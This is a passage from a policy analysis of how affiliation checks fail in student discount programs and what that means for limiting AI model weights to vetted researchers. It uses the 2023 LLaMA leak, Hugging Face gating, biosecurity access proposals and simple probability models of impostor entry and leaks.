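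This calculation assumes that the number of impostors stays the same, which may not hold once people can sell what they get. Sun, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *Having Your Cake and Eating It*, studied a similar problem in online shopping, where retailers refund generously to keep customers happy. On four underground forums they found 2,251 people offering to obtain fraudulent refunds for others, aimed at 264 retailers. A retailer may see each case as isolated and miss the organized business behind it. A student program that accepts a small loss per account can likewise attract resellers who open thousands of accounts, and *f* will rise. The provider may then have to close the program, as Cursor did.

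Public programs make similar compromises. The federal insurance marketplace allows several enrollments under one Social Security number so that a person whose number was stolen can still get coverage. GitHub instead limited each academic address to one account.

Ferguson told CalMatters that the ultimate goal for California's colleges was zero fraud, but his office stopped pursuing an application fee of up to $10 when fraud declined. The fee might have deterred people who apply in bulk, but real students would also have had to pay it.

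### Who gains from high and low figures

Verification vendors benefit from high fraud figures. SheerID published the 60% and 58% figures after news broke of the Taobao trade in academic accounts. On the same page, its chief executive urged retailers to replace email checks with the kind of service SheerID sells. The numbers may be accurate, but SheerID had no commercial reason to point out that some of the 21,000 refused shoppers could have been students. It would also benefit from publishing a low false acceptance rate for its service, if an independent tester had measured one.

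Providers have more reason to say nothing. A company that published a high false acceptance rate would tell fraudsters that its check was easy to pass, and might alarm partners whose products it gives away. It might also cast doubt on its student numbers, which are in the millions at both GitHub and JetBrains. Even a rate that made business sense would be awkward to defend. McKenzie observes that these trade-offs are hard to discuss openly, since no politician wants to be known for favoring benefits fraud.

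Some companies also earn money from ineligible users. Lifeline paid phone companies for each subscriber and relied on them to check eligibility. In the pandemic internet program, the FCC Office of Inspector General traced the false school claims to sales agents who earned commissions on enrollments, and found that agents for a handful of companies were responsible for most of them. Student software programs do not usually pay anyone per approval, but an employee whose job is to increase student sign-ups has little reason to look for ineligible users.

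## What the evidence implies for restricting model weights to academics

Some fraud is tolerable in a student discount because the losses are limited, but those limits do not apply to restricted weights. In 2023 Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights about a week after it began taking requests from researchers.

### How LLaMA became public

Meta had restricted a language model to researchers before. It announced OPT-175B in May 2022, and by late July more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested it. Meta had approved 668 of them, in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories (Meta, 2022). It prioritized applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at an academic institution or industry laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. It screened each request by hand for accuracy and consistency before sending a download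 link.

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes and again invited applications from academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories. The announcement did not explain what proof of affiliation applicants needed. According to the introduction to a LLaMA request form, which appears on Hugging Face's *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, Meta would review each applicant's use case and use the answers only to assess eligibility. Meta may have used the same criteria as for OPT-175B, but far more people applied. It released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had over 100,000 requests, according to The New York Times (2023). 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported that industry researchers were among those who complained that Meta had refused them for no apparent reason.

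On March 3, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download from one another rather than a central server (date from The Verge Today). The leaker reportedly also proposed a change to LLaMA's public code page that would have replaced Meta's request form with the torrent. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its kind yet released to the public.

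An independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023) told The Verge that while downloading the torrent, he found a working link in it to Meta's own server, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. He said he downloaded the files from Meta and told others about the link, which Meta shut off within two hours. He said he then copied everything to another hosting service in about 90 minutes, and he assumed thousands of people downloaded LLaMA from there.

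Meta checked the applicant, but its server gave the files to anyone with the applicant's link. An email check has a similar weakness.

The leaker's identity is not public. shawwn, who had no inside knowledge of the approval process, made an informed guess that an approved applicant was responsible, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could match the link to a name. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but Meta did not say whether the leaker was one of them. The leaker could have been a genuine researcher, an impostor with false credentials, or someone who had taken a researcher's link.

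If the leaker was a genuine researcher, even a perfect affiliation check would have approved them. The check would have confirmed who they were and where they worked, and the leak would still have happened because they broke the terms.

Meta tried to get copies removed. GitHub told one user that Meta had requested a takedown for copyright infringement, and the user's page went offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. Neither step removed the files from computers that already had them. Meta said it would keep sharing its research openly, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

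In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They called the leak predictable and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's computers. The senators acknowledged that having the full model allows research that is harder to do with closed systems.

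### How Hugging Face gates models today

Many developers now distribute their weights through Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million AI models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). A developer can "gate" a model there, so that users must request access before downloading it.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that, by default, anyone who requests access and agrees to share a username and email address with the developer gets the files immediately. The developer can add questions about the user's employer, country or planned use, and a box for promising to follow the terms, but with automatic approval nobody has to read the answers before the download starts.

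Developers who want to vet applicants have to switch to manual approval. They can then review requests on the site or verify applicants elsewhere and send Hugging Face the decisions. Developers can also add their own conditions, as Paige does by requiring an institutional address for Virchow2. Access to a gated model can therefore require anything from a click to a careful review, and an outsider cannot tell which from the label alone.

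Hugging Face gives access to individuals, not whole organizations, but one approval can cover many models. In a gated collection, described in Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a user whom the developer approves for one model can open all the others, including any the developer adds later. This saves researchers from filling in the same form repeatedly. It would be a poor fit for a collection of harmless models that later gained a dangerous one, because the developer would have approved the early applicants with only the harmless models in mind.

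A developer can withdraw access at any time without notice, but this only blocks further downloads. The developer can also refuse a request, after which that user cannot ask again.

Requests for Meta's later Llama models, which it no longer reserved for researchers, show that an affiliation field may establish little. Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* asks for a legal name, birth date, email address, country, organization and job title. Approved users get a download link by email, according to Meta's *Getting the models*. In *Got rejected because I didn't fill the Affiliation field*, AdirTuval wrote that Meta had refused a request from a student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, possibly because the field was blank. In *Rejected and No Way of Resubmitting?*, a user reported getting access after reapplying with only one change, entering a university's name as the affiliation.

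That user may well have been an honest student, and Meta was fixing a technical problem with downloads around the same time. But an impostor could have typed the same name.

### Proposals to reserve weights for verified researchers

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give only vetted people access to powerful models. Google DeepMind's approach, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), includes restricting models with dangerous abilities to vetted groups of users. The paper covers access to the weights separately and proposes limiting how many people can reach the files on their own authority. A person can therefore qualify to use a model without qualifying to hold a copy.

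*Beyond the Binary* (2026) comes closest to proposing that model weights be restricted to academics. It recommends that developers leave most models open but let only "credentialed researchers" download those that exceed a safety threshold and still have clear scientific benefits. It also recommends sandboxes, controlled computing environments where researchers can work with a model without getting the raw files.

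Much of the other work concerns biology, where a model that helps design useful proteins might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models do not represent a user's intent and cannot refuse a request the way a chatbot can. Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, including rules about who gets it.

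NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to each tool's risk, with checks ranging from none to documents about the project and oversight by an institution. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also wants developers to apply clear and consistent criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user. Yassif, who works on biosecurity there, wrote that NTI's next steps were to define the risk levels clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate the approach.

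*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system modeled on the rules that make banks verify their customers. Research institutions would vouch for their own people and accept responsibility for vetting them, much as NIH's signing officials do. Software would then screen the biological sequences that the model generates, and the provider would watch for activity that doesn't fit the researcher's stated purpose. Screening and monitoring work only if the provider can see how people use the model. If a researcher downloads the weights and runs them privately, the only protection left is the institution's assurance that it vetted the researcher.

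*BioTIER* (2026) recommends that AI systems give some sensitive biological information only to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and refuse more dangerous requests from almost everyone. It notes that neighboring fields verify users by affiliation, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity. So there is almost no record from which to estimate how well such verification would work.

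*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a technical alternative in which the developer releases all the weights, but some abilities work only for people with a secret key that specifies how to rearrange the weights. Everyone can use and study the public version, but the developer still has to decide who gets the key, and an authorized user could pass it on. A key is far smaller than the model, so it might be even easier to leak.

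### The case against an affiliation check for dangerous weights

The case against relying on affiliation checks has four premises: the checks let in some ineligible people, someone determined to get in can try again or buy an account, one copy of the weights is enough to cause the harm the restriction was meant to prevent, and nobody can recall that copy. If all four are true, a check that works well enough for a discount can be inadequate for dangerous weights.

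**Affiliation checks let in ineligible people.** This is the best-supported premise, since graduates, ghost students and GAO's invented applicants have all gotten past checks by software companies or colleges. No developer appears to have published a false acceptance rate for any check for restricted weights.

**A determined applicant can try again.** If each attempt has a false acceptance rate of *a* and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting in at least once in *k* attempts is

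1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a check wrongly accepts 5% of fraudulent applications, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one gets through. To keep that chance to 5%, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 0.26%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a check meets that rate, a tester would need to submit nearly 1,200 fraudulent applications and have every one refused.

The formula assumes that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next, which is often false. Suppose a reviewer accepts 5% of forged designs but always makes the same decision about the same design. Someone who submits one design 20 times still has only a 5% chance of acceptance. An applicant who learns from refusals does better than the formula predicts. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, ten attempts give a 63% chance of at least one acceptance.

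Limiting attempts helps if the developer can recognize repeat applicants. If each fraudulent application has a 5% chance of approval, a limit of three reduces an impostor's chance of entry to 14%. But an applicant who uses several names gets three attempts with each, and academic accounts have sold for only a few dollars. The formula also gives the chance that at least one of 20 different impostors gets in when each applies once.

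Someone with a bought student email account would struggle to get into a program that asks for publications, but someone with a professor's stolen account might get in by citing the professor's real publications. Reading them would confirm that the professor exists and works in the field, but not that she sent the request. To check that, the developer would have to contact her another way, such as by calling a number from the university's directory.

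**One leaked copy is enough to defeat the restriction.** LLaMA supports this premise, since a single torrent made its weights available to people outside the access program. A thief might instead keep the weights secret, but that protects the public only if the thief is not someone the developer feared would misuse them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a recipient can do without the developer's help or knowledge, including removing a model's safety mechanisms, shrinking it to run more cheaply and redistributing the result.

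A copy of a model's weights is less useful to someone who can't run the model. According to shawwn, the largest LLaMA model could run on one processor that cost about $2 an hour to rent. Fewer people could run a model that needs many such processors, but a company or a well-funded criminal group still could.

**Nobody can recall the weights once a fraudster has a copy.** Takedown notices can make a file harder to find on major websites, and Meta's notices probably had some effect. But they can't remove files from a private hard drive, and a fraudster is unlikely to delete them on request. The weights become less valuable as better models appear, so the harm from an old copy may fall over time.

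A better check therefore helps a discount program much more than a weights program. Suppose it cuts false acceptance from 20% to 5%. A discount program would admit a quarter as many ineligible applicants and lose about a quarter as much money to them. For a weights program facing 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one impostor gets in would fall only from 99% to 64%. Most of the harm comes with the first successful entry, so the developer gains little by stopping most of the others.

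The argument applies only to weights that would do serious damage in the wrong hands. The senators' examples of what people had done with LLaMA by June 2023 were modest. They included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its creators took down after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. shawwn expected the benefits of the leak to outweigh the harm. Meta's access restrictions failed to keep the files private, but the result was not catastrophic. If a model's leak would be tolerable, an affiliation check may be a reasonable way to keep out casual misusers and commercial users.

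### The chance of a leak after approval

Even if every recipient is eligible, the risk grows with their number. Let *q* be the chance that one recipient leaks the weights, whether on purpose, through carelessness or because someone steals them from the recipient's computer. If *N* recipients act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

| Recipients | 0.01% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
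|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the true value of *q*. If LLaMA had one leaker among 4,000 recipients, that would suggest 0.025%, but this estimate is very rough because Meta may have approved many of the 4,000 after March 3, when the files were already public and recipients had no reason to leak them.

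Vice called the LLaMA leak the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked, which implies that OPT-175B had not leaked in the ten months since Meta announced it. Meta's manual screening may have helped. But if each of the 668 recipients had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of no leak would have been about 51%. Many fewer people also wanted OPT-175B, so its recipients were probably less tempted to share it.

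The recipients of a model are not fully independent. Researchers may keep the weights on the same university cluster, where one break-in exposes every copy. All of them will also be more tempted to leak a model that the public badly wants, and a developer may not know in advance how strong that temptation is. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, its average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients is about 47% instead of 63%. Shared risks therefore make a leak less likely than the formula suggests for the same average *q*, but still not unlikely.

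The risk of a leak also adds up over time, because a researcher's copy of the weights, unlike a student discount, can last for years. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the first leak would come after about one year on average in a program with 1,000 recipients, and after about ten years in one with 100.

The leak formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much an affiliation check reduces the chance of a leak. In the earlier example with a 5% false acceptance rate, a program admitted 594 eligible people and 17 ineligible ones. If each eligible person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights and each ineligible person has a 10% chance, the chance of a leak is about 91%. Rejecting all 17 ineligible people would lower it to 45%, and the remaining risk would come entirely from people who belonged in the program. The 10% figure is invented, so these results are only illustrative.

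### Small programs, faculty vetting, traceability and delay

A program for dangerous weights can have fewer recipients than a student discount, so the developer can spend far more time on each application. At half an hour per request, NIH's estimate for a signing official, 100 requests would take 50 hours. The 100,000 requests that Meta received for LLaMA would have taken one person about 25 years of full-time work. A small program can run checks that would be impossible for GitHub, and fewer people could leak the files.

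Fraud in student programs is also a poor guide to faculty vetting. A graduate whose university mailbox still works, a ghost student and a forged timetable would all fail a check that accepted only permanent faculty with a record of relevant research. NIH's recorded violations include no such impostor, though its monitoring was limited. The Mabna case is more relevant. If the prosecutors are right, the faculty route is harder to exploit, but thieves can still use it.

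Even if only professors can apply, their students and postdoctoral researchers would often need the files too, because they do much of the work in a laboratory. If 100 professors each give ten people access to the weights, *N* is 1,000 instead of 100. At a 0.1% chance per person, the risk of a leak rises from 9.5% to 63%. The developer can avoid some of this increase by approving each person who can copy the files, or by requiring the laboratory to keep them where most members can use the model but cannot copy it.

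Tying access to a named institution can make a leak less likely. A researcher who leaks weights risks her job, and her whole university may lose access, as it could under NIH's rules. The developer can also mark each copy, as Google does with AlphaFold 3. Meta could probably have used the link in the LLaMA torrent to identify the applicant who received it. If deterrence halved *q*, each recipient's chance of leaking the weights, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients would fall from 63% to 39%.

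Deterrence works best on people who used their real names and have careers to lose. If a thief applied through a professor's account, tracing the leak would identify the professor. Tracing also happens only after the leak. Meta shut off the leaked link within hours of its becoming widely known, but other people already had the files.

Even a restriction that eventually fails can be useful if it delays wide access. A few months might give software makers time to repair flaws that the model can find, or health agencies time to prepare. Shah and colleagues recommend using AI to strengthen such defenses, for example by patching critical infrastructure quickly. The delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. LLaMA stayed restricted for about a week, which would rarely be long enough.

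These replies are good arguments for a small program with strict vetting, but much weaker arguments for one that checks an institutional email address and then sends the weights to thousands of people.

### Hosted access and copied files

The senators raised the alternative of letting researchers use the model on the developer's computers. An impostor can get past that program's check too, and the retry formula is the same, but the mistake doesn't have to last as long. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, improve its safeguards and end a user's access. The developer loses all these controls over a downloaded copy.

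| After a mistaken approval | Hosted model | Sandbox without raw files | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider see misuse? | Yes, if its monitoring works | Yes, if its monitoring works | No |
| Can it end access? | Yes | Yes | It can only block new downloads |
| Can it improve the safeguards? | Yes | Yes | Not on the existing copy |
| What can the impostor keep? | Answers | Results taken out of the sandbox | The whole model |

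AI companies and research organizations already restrict access to models they host. If someone approved for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program, abuses a hosted model, OpenAI can close the account. Biohub lets scientists use biological models through its own platform and requires a separate application to work with restricted keywords or sequences. Reviews can take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. That is a long wait for an honest scientist, but Biohub can reverse its decision.

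Hosting also has weaknesses. Resellers could replace the accounts that Anthropic banned during the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training another model without making them worse for ordinary customers. Distillation takes many requests, and the developer has a chance to detect it at each one, while a person who downloads the weights gets the whole model at once. Monitoring helps less when a single answer could do serious harm, so the developer has to screen those answers before sending them.

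Scientists may also want a model's weights so they can examine its internal workings, retrain it for a rare language or repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. A host can make an experiment impossible to repeat by changing the model or shutting it down. But a laboratory without expensive processors may find a hosted model easier to use than downloaded weights. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends supervised online access partly to reach more researchers.

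A sandbox can support more of this work than a question-and-answer service if it lets researchers test or retrain the model without taking the weights out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes similar environments for hazardous biological data used to train AI. Researchers and their institutions would sign agreements, and researchers would log in with multi-factor authentication and work under continuous monitoring. The developer or a government would have to pay for the computing and staff, and a security flaw in the sandbox could still let someone take the weights.

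The senators asked Meta when it considered full access necessary despite the risk. A developer could ask each applicant the same question, offer hosted access or a sandbox to those who don't need the files, and send weights only to the few who do. With ten recipients and a 0.1% chance of a leak from each, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1%, provided that nobody but the recipients could copy the files.
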